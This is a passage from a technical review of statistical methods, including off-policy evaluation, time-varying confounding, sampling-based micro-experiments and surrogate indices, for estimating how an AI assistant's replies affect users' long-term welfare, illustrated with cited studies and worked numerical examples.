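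Jiang and Li prove that this estimator is unbiased when the developer knows μ, however poor the outcome model is. A better outcome model reduces the variance. If the developer has to estimate μ as well, the estimator is still consistent as long as either the model of μ or the outcome model is right. The developer must fit the outcome model to different people from those it is applied to, for instance by splitting the data in half and applying the model fitted on each half to the other. The developer must also evaluate a regime on different people from those it was learned from, because a developer who learns a regime from 800 users and evaluates it on the same 800 will tend to overestimate how well it works.

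| Estimator | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted average | None if μ is known | High |
| Self-normalized average | Small, and shrinks with more data | Lower |
| Per-decision average | None if μ is known | Lower only if part of the outcome arrives early |
| Outcome model alone | Hard to measure if the model is wrong | Usually low |
| Doubly robust | None if μ is known | Low with a good outcome model |

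Kallus and Uehara note that the doubly robust estimator can do worse than both the plain and the self-normalized averages when its outcome model is wrong, and that it isn't guaranteed to stay within a sensible range. They propose alternatives that avoid both problems.

### The cost of a long horizon

Each additional coin toss halves the number of records that match a fixed rule. With two decision points, a quarter of the records match, each with a weight of 4. With ten, about one in a thousand does. With 20, about one in a million does, and a single user with a weight of about a million determines the whole estimate.

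The effective sample size measures this loss:

ESS = (Σ W)² / Σ W²

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision. For 200 users with a weight of 4 and 600 with a weight of 0, it is 800² / (200 × 16) = 200.

The loss is smaller when the new policy resembles the old one. Suppose the old policy challenges users half the time and the new one does so 60% of the time, regardless of their history. After 20 decision points, the effective sample size is about 46% of the number of users. If the new policy challenges them 80% of the time, the effective sample size falls to about 0.2% of the number of users. Old conversations can therefore be useful for evaluating a slight change of style, or a rule with two or three decision points, but not a new approach to months of conversations.

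Jiang and Li tested a cautious way to use such estimates. Their method mixes a learned policy with the old one in various proportions and subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each mixture's estimated value. It then adopts the mixture with the highest result, or keeps the old policy if no mixture beats it. In a simulated driving task, the method produced larger improvements with the doubly robust estimator than with importance weighting, and the two were about equally safe when the candidate policies were deliberately bad. An assistant's developer could use this method to decide which policies to test in a trial.

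A cleverer estimator can't remove the cost of a long horizon without further assumptions. Jiang and Li consider the case in which the outcome arrives only at the end and the whole history may matter, as in a series of conversations about a romance. They show that no unbiased estimator can have a variance per person below

Σ over t of E[W²₁:ₜ₋₁ · Var(V(Hₜ))]

Each term multiplies the uncertainty about what happens next by the square of the weight accumulated so far. The last term covers the uncertainty in the final outcome. In the romance study, a doubly robust estimator with a perfect outcome model would reach this limit, a standard error of 1.46 points. The self-normalized average is already close, at 1.50. A trial that gave all 800 users the regime would have a standard error of 0.75.

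Marginalized weights get around the limit by assuming that a short description of the person's current state contains everything that matters for the future. Instead of multiplying ratios over the whole history, the developer estimates how common each state would be under the new policy at each step:

[share in state s under π / share in state s under μ] × [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)]

Suppose the romance study had 20 weekly conversations, and the user's next state and final score depended only on whether they were currently progressing or stuck and on the latest reply. The developer could estimate how each reply affects a user's state the following week, using about half of the users in each state. Combining these estimates week by week would give the share of users stuck in week 20 under the new policy. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance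 Sampling* (2019) proves that, with a finite number of states, the error of such an estimator grows only polynomially with the number of steps, whereas the variance of ordinary weights can grow exponentially.

This limitation is serious here because the method would put a user who is stuck after one reassuring reply in the same state as a user who is stuck after ten, and so miss the harm from repetition that Anderson and colleagues describe. The developer could fix this by adding the number of earlier reassurances to the state, but each addition leaves fewer users in each state, and nobody knows in advance which parts of a person's history matter.

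### When the action is text

So far, the action has been a choice between two kinds of reply, but in an ordinary log it is the full text of the reply. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A provider that kept its old model can therefore compute μ for any logged reply. Most medical researchers can't compute the equivalent probability for a doctor's decisions.

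The resulting weights are rarely usable, because small differences in token probabilities multiply over a whole reply. If the new model gives each token of a 300-token reply a probability 5% lower than the old model did, the whole reply becomes about five million times less likely. Two models can give the same advice in the same tone and still almost never write the same reply.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) measured how badly this affects real models. Landesberg and Narayan took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and used replies from Llama 3.3 70B as the old data. They tried to estimate the quality of four alternatives: the same model run again, the same model with a different system prompt, a larger model, and a deliberately unhelpful one. For the three that differed from the original, the effective sample size was between 0.4% and 0.7% of the number of replies.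 For the identical model it should have been 100%, but it was 26%. They suspect that the recomputed probabilities were unreliable, perhaps because the service split the text into tokens differently or gave slightly different results each time. A provider could avoid part of this problem by saving the probabilities when the model writes the reply.

Landesberg and Narayan next smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size above 80%. The estimates still ranked only 47% of model pairs correctly, while guessing would get 50%. Only 19% to 49% of the old replies fell in the region that contains 90% of a new model's replies, so most of what it would write had few counterparts in the data. A high effective sample size therefore doesn't prove that the old data cover the new policy, though a low one is a clear warning that they may not.

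A much simpler method got 94% of the pairs right. The new models wrote fresh replies, and an automated judge, calibrated against a more expensive one, scored them. Adding the old data through a doubly robust estimator did not improve the result. But the target was the more expensive judge's score for a single reply. No user has received the fresh replies, so they have no delayed outcomes, and estimating long-term welfare this way would require a judge that can predict it from the text.

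Another approach gives more weight to old replies that resemble the new model's replies in meaning. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, have an automated judge score the new model's replies, then correct the judge using human ratings of the old ones. They represent each prompt-reply pair as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. They then choose weights that make the distribution of old replies match that of the new replies as closely as possible. This method avoids probabilities, and it gave more accurate estimates than importance weighting in their tests.

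This works only if the judge makes similar errors on replies that lie close together. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, warn that two texts that differ only by a negation can lie close together yet have entirely different consequences. "You should tell them how you feel" and "you shouldn't tell them how you feel" are an example.

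Other work on text has also concentrated on single replies that people judge immediately. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, use people's rankings of one model's replies to estimate how well a new model would agree with their preferences. Their weights require a fixed list of possible replies to each query, which had only seven entries in their synthetic tests. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate how often people would prefer a new model's text and use the result in training.

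### Coarser actions

A developer can make the problem easier by recording only the kind of reply, such as its style or whether the assistant used a tool. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) applies this idea to problems with very many actions. Its weight compares how likely the two policies are to produce any action with a given description, rather than that exact action. If both policies challenge users reasonably often, the weight for "challenge" will be moderate even when no two challenges share a sentence.

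This estimator is unbiased only if the description accounts for the action's whole effect on the outcome. *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* (Shimizu and Forastiere, 2023) calls this assumption unrealistic and proposes a doubly robust version that relies on weaker assumptions. The original assumption would be doubtful for advice, where one label can cover both gentle and blunt challenges.

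Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, call the resulting error the deployment gap. For a label c and a context x, it is

Δ(x, c) = E[Y | new wording of c] − E[Y | old wording of c]

where both averages are for context x. If blunt challenges lead to scores five points lower than gentle ones, the old data will overstate the new policy's value by five points wherever it challenges someone.

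Their solution is to keep the old wording. The new policy chooses a label, and the old model then writes replies until one of them has that label. If a proportion μ(c | x) of the old model's replies have the label, this takes 1/μ(c | x) attempts on average, so a style that it uses 5% of the time needs about 20. The gap is then zero by construction. The importance weight also becomes simpler, because the probability of the exact wording within a label is the same under both policies and cancels out:

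π(text | x) / μ(text | x) = π(c | x) / μ(c | x)

The developer no longer has to assume that wording is irrelevant, but must keep the old model running and can't improve the wording within a label. Schweisthal and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark of personalized movie descriptions, where a program trained on real people's responses supplied the reward. The average reward rose from 0.10 to 0.24. The test involved one decision and an immediate reaction, but over a long series of conversations, the weights for the labels would still multiply.

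The action can also be the instruction given to the model, as in the proposed trials of a general-purpose assistant. In *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) treat the prompt as the action and learn from feedback such as clicks. When there are many prompts, they also use the similarity between the sentences that different prompts produce, so a record from one prompt provides some evidence about others.

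| What counts as the action | What must be true |
|---|---|
| The exact text | The old model sometimes writes what the new one would |
| Text with a similar meaning | Similar replies have similar outcomes, or the judge makes similar errors on them |
| A style or tool label | The label accounts for the whole effect, or the wording within each label stays the same |
| An instruction to a particular model | The same model carries out the instruction later |

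Randomized instructions look like the best of these options for delayed outcomes. The developer knows the exact probability of each instruction, and holding an instruction constant for weeks, as a SMART would, limits the number of decision points. Ordinary logs lack this variation because every user had the same instruction.

### A pilot with a health coach

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied these estimators to real conversations between seven students and a health coach built on the language model Qwen3-235B. The coach could analyze data from the students' wearable devices, and the students rated 280 of its replies from one to five stars. The researchers reduced each reply to two choices: which tool the coach used, if any (web search, code or email), and whether it answered concisely or in detail.

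The coach had not recorded the probabilities of these choices, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them from the logs. They capped the weights at 50 and used a self-normalized estimator for tool success and engagement, and a doubly robust one for the ratings. They also combined the three measures into a total reward that weighted ratings more heavily for users with low health literacy and tool success more heavily for the others.

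| Policy | Total reward (95% interval) | Tool success and engagement | Rating (standardized) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) | 0.328 | −0.623 |
| Always use a tool | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) | 0.229 | −0.654 |
| Use tools according to simple rules | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) | 0.309 | −0.625 |
| The same rules, adjusted for health literacy | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) | 0.253 | −0.656 |

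Always using a tool had the highest total reward, but its interval overlaps all the others. It came last on the unweighted measure of tool success and engagement, where never using a tool came first, so the choice of policy depends on how the developer combines the rewards. The intervals may also be too narrow, because they come from resampling the 23 sessions as if they were independent, although only seven people produced them.

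The average concealed large differences between users. For people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered the estimated rating by 1.44 standard deviations compared with never using one. It also lowered tool success and engagement for this group, but improved both for people with high literacy and low confidence. Ozolcer and Bae recommend reporting results for each group, so that a good average does not hide harm to some users. This is sensible, but with only seven users across four groups, the harm they found may reflect the experience of one or two people.

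Ozolcer and Bae state that they treat each turn as a separate decision and do not claim an unbiased estimate of long-horizon value. The pilot also had no delayed outcome. It shows that a small team can apply the estimators to a real assistant's logs, but provides no evidence about whether using tools made anyone healthier.

### Simulating what happens next

A developer can also avoid importance weights by learning a model of the environment from old data and letting the new policy act inside it. This is difficult with language models because they must read each new observation before acting. Liu and colleagues therefore alternate between the world model and the agent. The world model turns the history into lists of numbers and generates the next observation by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The agent reads the observation and chooses an action, and this repeats until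 the world model predicts that the task is over. The agent's action probabilities also steer the simulation towards futures that fit its behavior. Another part of the model predicts the reward, which the researchers average over many simulated runs.

They tested the method on agents that answered questions from several documents, performed simulated science experiments, did household tasks in a text game, or shopped on a simulated website. To create policies of varying quality, they replaced some, all, or none of an agent's actions with random ones, then ran each policy to find its true score. The new and old policies were very different, with likelihood ratios spanning roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

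The world model ranked the policies well, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 between estimated and true scores, where 1 means the order was exactly right. The average correlation was −0.61 for ordinary importance weighting, −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.48 for the self-normalized average. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the self-normalized average's successes to weights so small that the computer rounded them to zero, which produced ties.

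Five of the six comparisons involved only five policies, so individual results are uncertain. In one household comparison, the correlation was 0.67 with an interval from −0.91 to 1.00. Random actions also make an agent obviously worse, whereas a developer choosing between two reasonable styles of advice would need to detect a much subtler difference. The method aims to rank policies, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether its estimates of their absolute values were accurate. They also warn that errors can build up across steps, and offer no bound on the total. The developer has to trust the model's predictions about situations that the old policy rarely produced, instead of relying on overlap.

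The rewards in these tests were scores for a correct answer, progress on an experiment, a completed chore or a suitable purchase. A program can calculate all of these when the task ends, which it can't do for user welfare. To evaluate advice about a romantic relationship, a world model would have to predict what the user does between conversations, how the other person reacts, and how satisfied the user is three months later. Most of this never appears in the log, and the model would still need delayed outcomes from real users to learn to predict the reward.

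## Confounding in usage data

Lonely people may turn to an assistant for company, and using it may make them more or less lonely. If heavy users end the year lonelier than light users, either process could be responsible. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) reports a 12-month survey of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

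*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found lower well-being among people who used chatbots for companionship, and a stronger association among those who used them more intensively. Heavier use could lower well-being, but the same pattern would appear if the unhappiest people used chatbots the most. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. They detected no significant effect on loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence or problematic use. This result does not contradict the surveys, because the trial did not vary whether people used a chatbot.

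Loneliness can also confound comparisons within a randomized trial. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) expected lonelier people to see their chatbot as more humanlike, and people who saw it that way to report greater effects on their social lives. Researchers did not assign how humanlike the chatbot seemed to each person, just as they did not assign who followed the advice in Luettgau's trial. Loneliness could therefore explain a link between seeing the chatbot as humanlike and reporting greater social effects.

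### When a confounder is also an effect

A confounder is a factor that affects both the action and the outcome. Time-varying confounding arises when such a factor changes over time and earlier actions affect it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. If isolated people also turn to AI more, human contact is both an effect of earlier use and a cause of later use.

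Suppose a coin toss decides whether each person uses an assistant lightly or heavily for the first month. Researchers then record who is lonely, and people choose their own level of use for the second month. Of the lonely people, 80% choose heavy use, compared with 20% of the others. At the end, researchers score each person's loneliness from 0 to 100. The numbers in this example are invented.

| State after the first month | Share after light use | Share after heavy use | Final loneliness if second month is light | Final loneliness if second month is heavy |
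|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not lonely | 70% | 40% | 30 | 25 |
| Lonely | 30% | 60% | 60 | 55 |

In this example, early heavy use makes more people lonely, while later heavy use gives some comfort. The unadjusted averages are 50.7 for people who were heavy users in both months and 32.9 for people who were light users in both, a difference of 17.8 points. Much of this gap exists because lonely people chose heavy use in the second month.

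An analyst might therefore compare heavy and light users in the same state after the first month. Heavy users now score five points lower in both states, so heavy use seems to help. But as in the romance example, adjusting for the state at one month hides the effect that early use had through that state, and an unrecorded factor such as supportive friends could add a false effect.

The formula by Robins that Murphy relied on, known as the g-formula, avoids both errors. It uses the midpoint state to predict the outcome, then averages over the states that the first action would produce:

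E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = Σ over o₂ of E[Y | a₁, o₂, a₂] · P(o₂ | a₁)

For heavy use in both months, the formula gives 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 55 = 43. For light use in both, it gives 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 60 = 39. The true effect is therefore an increase of four points, whereas the plain comparison gave 17.8 and the adjusted one −5. Light use followed by heavy use would produce the lowest loneliness, 34. If people had also chosen their use in the first month, the analyst would apply the formula separately to each group of people with the same starting history and average the results.

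Weighting gives the same answers. Each person is weighted by 1 divided by the probability of their second choice, given their state. Of 1,000 people with heavy use in the first month, 480 are lonely and choose heavy use again, and 80 are not lonely and choose it again. Weights of 1.25 and 5 turn these into 600 and 400, the numbers there would be if everyone had continued with heavy use. The weighted average is again 43.

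Both methods still work if supportive friends influence loneliness, provided that friends affect later use only through variables the researchers recorded. Both methods also need a record of the midpoint state. Without one, the analyst has only the plain comparison, and most usage logs contain no measure of loneliness.

### Other sources of confounding in a log

The way a model is chosen can also distort comparisons between models. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router, which sends each request to one of several models. If it sends harder requests to the larger model, that model can get lower average scores even if it would do better on any given request. Users create the same problem when they choose their own model. People in serious distress about a relationship might pick the strongest model, so its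 users could be worse off three months later than users of other models, despite receiving better advice.

The log may also omit part of what the assistant read. An assistant with memory receives notes from earlier conversations along with the new message. A note about a bereavement can change the reply, and the bereavement can also lower the user's later satisfaction. An analyst who sees only the messages cannot adjust for the bereavement. Frauen and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough to remove confounding from routing data.

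Users never tell the assistant about some other confounders. Suppose the other person in the romance calls, and the user feels better and stops asking the assistant about it. Heavy users will include few people who got a call, so they will look worse off for a reason unrelated to the assistant's replies. The assistant's earlier advice may have influenced the call, which makes the call another time-varying confounder. Researchers could adjust for it with the g-formula only if they asked users about such events and recorded when they happened.

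### Sampling a reply as a small experiment

Providers do have one source of randomization that requires no trial. A language model usually picks each token by a random draw, so given the same input, an assistant can challenge the user on one occasion and reassure them on another. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, argue that ordinary use therefore produces a steady supply of "micro experiments", each with a single participant. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, writes that chatbot engineers who deliberately experiment with responses are constantly running some version of a randomized trial, but doubts that observational chat data satisfy overlap or include every confounder.

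The argument about sampling is sound if the analyst has the model's full input, including the system prompt, memory notes and the conversation so far. Given that input and a fixed model and settings, only random numbers determine which reply the user gets, so sequential ignorability holds for that reply.

A provider could use this by drawing two replies from the same input, sending the first and storing the second. The analyst keeps the pairs in which one reply is a challenge and the other is reassurance. Both came from the same distribution, so either order was equally likely, and the effect is

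E[Y | challenge sent, reassurance stored] − E[Y | reassurance sent, challenge stored]

This needs no information about the user, because any hidden trait is equally common on both sides. Athey and colleagues also cover alternatives with unequal probabilities, in which case the provider must record the ratio of the probabilities.

If the provider stored no second reply, it can run the model again on the saved input. Athey and colleagues propose repeating this until the kind of reply the user received has appeared a set number of times. For example, if the user received a challenge and the set number is five, the runs stop at the fifth challenge. If that takes 20 runs, 20/5 = 4 is an unbiased estimate of 1 divided by the probability of a challenge, which is the weight the analyst needs. This method requires the original model version, input and settings, and providers eventually retire old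 models.

A replay that omits a memory note can make a reply appear to affect welfare when it doesn't. Suppose half of the users who send a certain message have a note about a bereavement. The assistant reassures 90% of them and 50% of the others, and challenges the rest. Bereaved users later score 40 for life satisfaction and the others score 60, whatever reply they receive. An analyst who replays the message without the note will find that it produces reassurance half the time, and will treat all these users as comparable. Challenged users will average 56.7 and reassured users 47.1, a difference of almost ten points even though the replies had no effect. A check that Athey and colleagues recommend would expose the mistake, because 70% of these users actually received reassurance, compared with 50% of the replays. Generating a second reply at the time of the original would have avoided the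 problem, since the note would have been included both times.

For many inputs, the assistant gives the same kind of reply almost every time. If it challenges a certain group of users once in a hundred conversations, only about 2% of the stored pairs will contain one reply of each kind. With 10,000 conversations and scores that have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error would be about 2.8 points, compared with 0.6 if the two kinds were equally likely. Athey and colleagues recommend leaving out the most extreme cases. The result then applies only to people who could easily have received either kind of reply, and may exclude the vulnerable users developers worry about most.

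The estimate also applies to challenges as the model usually writes them, including any extra length or bluntness. Athey and colleagues consider this the right quantity for a provider deciding whether to produce more of these replies. It would mislead a provider that planned to have the model write gentler ones.

Sampling removes confounding only from the choice of reply. It does not randomize which model people choose, how often they return, what else happens in their lives or who answers a survey. Because each reply is random given its input, an analyst could in principle use importance weights to evaluate a different way of replying over many turns, but the weights are multiplied across turns and their product soon becomes unusable. A comparison between users who received ten replies and users who received two would still reflect the users' own choices.

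### Adding a small experiment to a large log

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) addresses the confounding that arises when users choose their own model. It combines a large log of ordinary use, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that runs any model on a stored prompt. The simulator provides the text that each model would have written, and the experiment provides unbiased scores for such text.

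For a prompt x and a model a, they prove that the average outcome is

q(x, a) = average of r(x, m) over the outputs m that model a writes for x

where r(x, m) is the average score for output m and prompt x in the experiment. The log does not appear in this result. Scores in the log come from people who chose the model, and a reader who likes concise prose may both choose a concise model and rate it highly. The log can still make the estimates more precise once the experiment and simulator have made the comparison valid.

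Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using the log by their regret, which is how far the model recommended for each task fell short of the best available model. One method pools the log and the experiment in a single regression and uses the experimental data to set the log's weight. Another learns useful features from the log but takes the scores only from the experiment.

| Test | Method with the lowest regret |
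|---|---|
| Simulated scores, 20,000 log records and 20 randomized ones | Pooled regression at all six levels of confounding |
| Simulated scores, 20,000 log records and 100 randomized ones | Experiment alone at five of six levels |
| Simulated scores, 2,000 log records and 100 randomized ones | Pooled regression at the three lower levels, log alone at the three higher ones |
| Judged news summaries, averaged over 48 settings | Pooled regression |
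| Code patches, scored by adding up size, locality and focus | Experiment with features learned from the log |
| Code patches, scored mainly on whether the fix works | Log alone or pooled regression |

Surprisingly, the log alone did best where confounding was strongest, but its lead was less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the main comparison on real summaries, the log helped most when randomized scores were scarce. With 2,000 log records and 20 randomized ones, the best method that used the log had a regret of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomized records, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121. Randomized data on delayed outcomes will probably be scarce too. But the scores here came from automated judges and software tests, and the researchers created both the log and the experiment by resampling the same stored outputs.

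The theorem assumes that a user's hidden state does not affect the model's output once the analyst knows the prompt and the model. This is reasonable for a single reply. In a longer conversation, a user with supportive friends might respond to a challenge from the assistant by describing a frank talk with one of them, while an isolated user might repeat the same worry. The assistant's next reply depends on that message, so the rest of the conversation depends on the user's hidden state. The simulator cannot supply the user's message because it reproduces only the assistant. Jin and Syrgkanis state that their assumption fails in multi-round interactions and leave that case for future work.

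### Confounded ratings

The ratings that developers already use for training can have the same defect. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, point out that people who use hate speech are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly. A model trained on those ratings could learn that hateful text pleases readers in general.

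Lin and colleagues trained language models on data from readers who had been randomly assigned texts. They used importance weights to account for the difference between the new model's choice of texts and the random assignment. A doubly robust version added a model of readers' responses. For one test, they used an experiment in which people read texts about the Hong Kong protests and rated, from 0 to 100, how far the United States should support Hong Kong. They reversed the sign of every rating used to train the response model, so that the most persuasive texts appeared the least persuasive.

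Training that relied on the response model alone became significantly worse. The doubly robust version did not, because its weighted part still used the original randomized ratings. It even improved, which the researchers could not explain. When the ratings were not reversed, the simpler weighted method did better than the doubly robust one on this dataset, perhaps because responses were hard to predict and the extra model mainly added noise. The experiments used Llama 2, a small model from 2023, with GPT-4 as the main judge, and measured people's immediate responses.

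Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, examine a problem that arises when people rate replies to their own prompts. Medical experts ask more specialized questions, get replies full of jargon, and may like them because of the jargon. A reward model could learn from their ratings that everyone likes jargon in answers to medical questions.

They tested this with comparisons in which some raters wanted helpfulness and others wanted harmlessness. In the original data, each group had rated only its own kind of prompt. An existing version of the dataset added artificial ratings for the missing combinations, so they could vary how closely a rater's aim matched the type of prompt. When the match was perfect, all three reward models they trained scored below 55% on combinations absent from the training data (guessing would score 50%). Accuracy rose as the training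 data included more mismatched combinations. A design that kept the two aims separate and discouraged the model from using the type of prompt as a clue improved accuracy further, but could not replace the missing data.

The researchers knew every rater's aim, but developers usually don't. They suggest asking people to explain their choices and deliberately collecting combinations that are rare in ordinary use. A model that predicts later welfare would need similar care. People who ask about divorce may be less satisfied three months later whatever the assistant tells them, and a model trained on their conversations could wrongly predict that practical advice about divorce will make people unhappy.

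### Who answers the follow-up

Delayed outcomes add a source of bias that immediate ratings largely avoid, because researchers must reach users again and some don't respond. Suppose a trial randomly assigns users to an assistant that challenges them or one that reassures them, and the two styles work equally well. In each group, half the users end with a score of 70 and half with 40, so the true average is 55. Among reassured users, 60% answer the final survey regardless of their score. Among challenged users, 60% of those who did well answer, but only 20% of those who did badly, because the rest resent the assistant and have left. Respondents therefore average 55 in the reassured group and 62.5 in the challenged group, so challenging users appears to add 7.5 points.

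Randomizing the replies does not prevent this, because the replies affect who stays. Researchers can give more weight to remaining users who resemble those who dropped out, but this works only if the recorded data account for the link between dropping out and the outcome. In the example, whether people answer depends on the score itself, so researchers would need another way to reach at least some of the missing users, such as a phone call or a larger payment.

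Volunteer bias arises when the people who choose to join a trial differ from other users in how they respond, so a result that is correct for the volunteers can be wrong for users overall. Suppose a challenging style raises motivated people's scores by 6 points and lowers everyone else's by 2. If 80% of volunteers are motivated, the trial will find an average gain of 4.4 points. If only 30% of all users are motivated, giving everyone the style would add just 0.4. Researchers can reweight the volunteers to match the wider population if they measured motivation and recruited enough unmotivated people. An opt-in mode for long-term welfare would have the same problem, since its users would have chosen it partly because they wanted to change something.

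### Bounds and instruments

When an important factor is missing from the data, researchers can still work out how much it could matter. The simplest way is to calculate the range of results that are possible given the missing data. In the survey example, 40% of challenged users and 60% of reassured users answered. The missing scores could be anywhere from 0 to 100, so the true effect of a challenge could be anywhere from −48 to +52 points. If 95% of both groups had answered, the range would have been only 10 points wide, so persistent follow-up helps more than any later correction could.

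Sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on hidden confounding and calculates the range of results possible within that limit. Suppose challenges and reassurance appear equally common among users with a certain history, but a hidden factor could have doubled or halved the odds of a challenge. The true probability of a challenge for any user then lies between 1/3 and 2/3, and the user's weight lies between 1.5 and 3 instead of being 2. If half of the challenged users scored 70 and half scored 40, their corrected average lies between 50 and 60. If half of the reassured users scored 60 and half scored 30, their corrected average lies between 40 and 50. A hidden factor of this strength could therefore erase the advantage of a challenge but not reverse it.

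Researchers cannot tell from the data whether doubling the odds is a reasonable limit. They can compare it with the influence of factors they recorded, but an unrecorded one may be stronger. The limit also becomes less informative over many decisions. If each of ten decisions has the same uncertainty, a person's combined weight could be anywhere from about one-eighteenth to 58 times its calculated value. Frauen and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis for preference data as a direction for research.

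An instrumental variable gives an estimate instead of a range. It changes the action, shares no causes with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the action. Athey and colleagues mention, as an example, a change to the system prompt that makes replies friendlier on average but not in every case. Suppose a provider randomly gives half its users a prompt that raises the share of challenging replies from 30% to 50%, and their later satisfaction rises from 55 to 56. Dividing the 1-point gain by the increase of 0.2 gives an effect of 5 points for users whose reply changed because of the prompt. This estimate also requires that the prompt never turned a challenging reply into a reassuring one.

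The requirement that the prompt work only through challenges is hard to meet because a new prompt can change the tone of every reply. If a warmer tone accounted for half of the 1-point gain, the true effect of a challenge would be 2.5 points instead of 5. The provider could avoid this problem by asking only whether the new prompt helps, which the randomized comparison measures directly.

The same calculation applies to how much people use an assistant. In the abstention trial by Zhao and colleagues, about four fifths of the two-week group complied. Dividing the 0.10 standard deviation reduction in loneliness by 0.8 gives roughly 0.13 for those who complied. This estimate is correct only if the assignment affected loneliness solely by stopping people from using AI, and not by prompting them to be more sociable.

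## Short-term signals that stand in for late outcomes

A trial takes three months to measure a three-month outcome, and methods that analyze the late outcome directly, such as Qian's for micro-randomized trials, don't shorten this delay. A surrogate is an early measurement that researchers use in place of a late outcome. For example, cancer researchers often measure tumor size because survival takes years to observe. With a good surrogate for later welfare, developers could judge a new assistant within weeks.

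### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. They start with a short experiment that randomly assigns people to a new treatment or the usual one and records early measurements, S, but ends before the late outcome, Y, arrives. They also need older records of people for whom both S and Y are known. These records don't have to include the new treatment. The analyst uses them to fit a regression:

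index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here X is whatever researchers knew about each person beforehand. The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the two groups' average index values.

If the regression is linear, this amounts to multiplying the treatment's effect on each early measurement by that measurement's coefficient and adding the results. Suppose that in a provider's records, each extra point of satisfaction with the assistant in week 2 (on a 0–10 scale) is associated with 3 extra points of life satisfaction in week 12 (on a 0–100 scale). If a new version raises week-2 satisfaction by 1 point, the index predicts a 3-point gain in life satisfaction in week 12.

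Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a California program of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In an earlier trial, researchers had randomized people at several sites and followed them for 36 quarters, or nine years. Athey and colleagues treated the Riverside site as the short experiment, hid its late outcomes, and fitted the index to 13,725 people at three other sites. They checked the result against the effect in Riverside's full data, an increase in employment of 6.4 percentage points averaged over the nine years.

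| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The program's effect was large at first and then faded, so an analyst who took the first six quarters as typical would have estimated nearly twice the true effect. The index came close to the true effect using the same six quarters of data. With only one quarter of data, its estimate was far too low, so researchers can't measure as early as they like.

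### Effects that bypass the early measurements

The method's main assumption, surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. Among people with the same S and X, knowing who received the treatment must not help predict Y.

This could easily fail for an assistant. Suppose the old version coached people through writing difficult messages, and the new version writes the messages for them. Users' week-2 satisfaction rises by 1 point, so the index predicts that their life satisfaction in week 12 will rise by 3. But they also get less practice, and their skill at handling such conversations, which the provider doesn't measure, falls by 2 points. If each point of skill adds 2.5 points to week-12 life satisfaction, the true effect is 3 − 5 = −2, and the provider launches a version that leaves people worse off.

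Testing the skill in week 2 would solve the problem, as long as the older records included the same test. The main reason to use several surrogates is to correct errors like this one. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertisement judged by clicks. Clicks on informative advertisements may predict purchases well, but clickbait gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website as a second surrogate would reduce the error.

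Surrogacy can also fail because of a hidden common cause. Cheerful people may rate an assistant highly and also remain satisfied with their lives. Part of the coefficient of 3 would then reflect their temperament, which a new version of the assistant does not change. Asking about life satisfaction before the experiment and including the answer in X would remove some of this bias.

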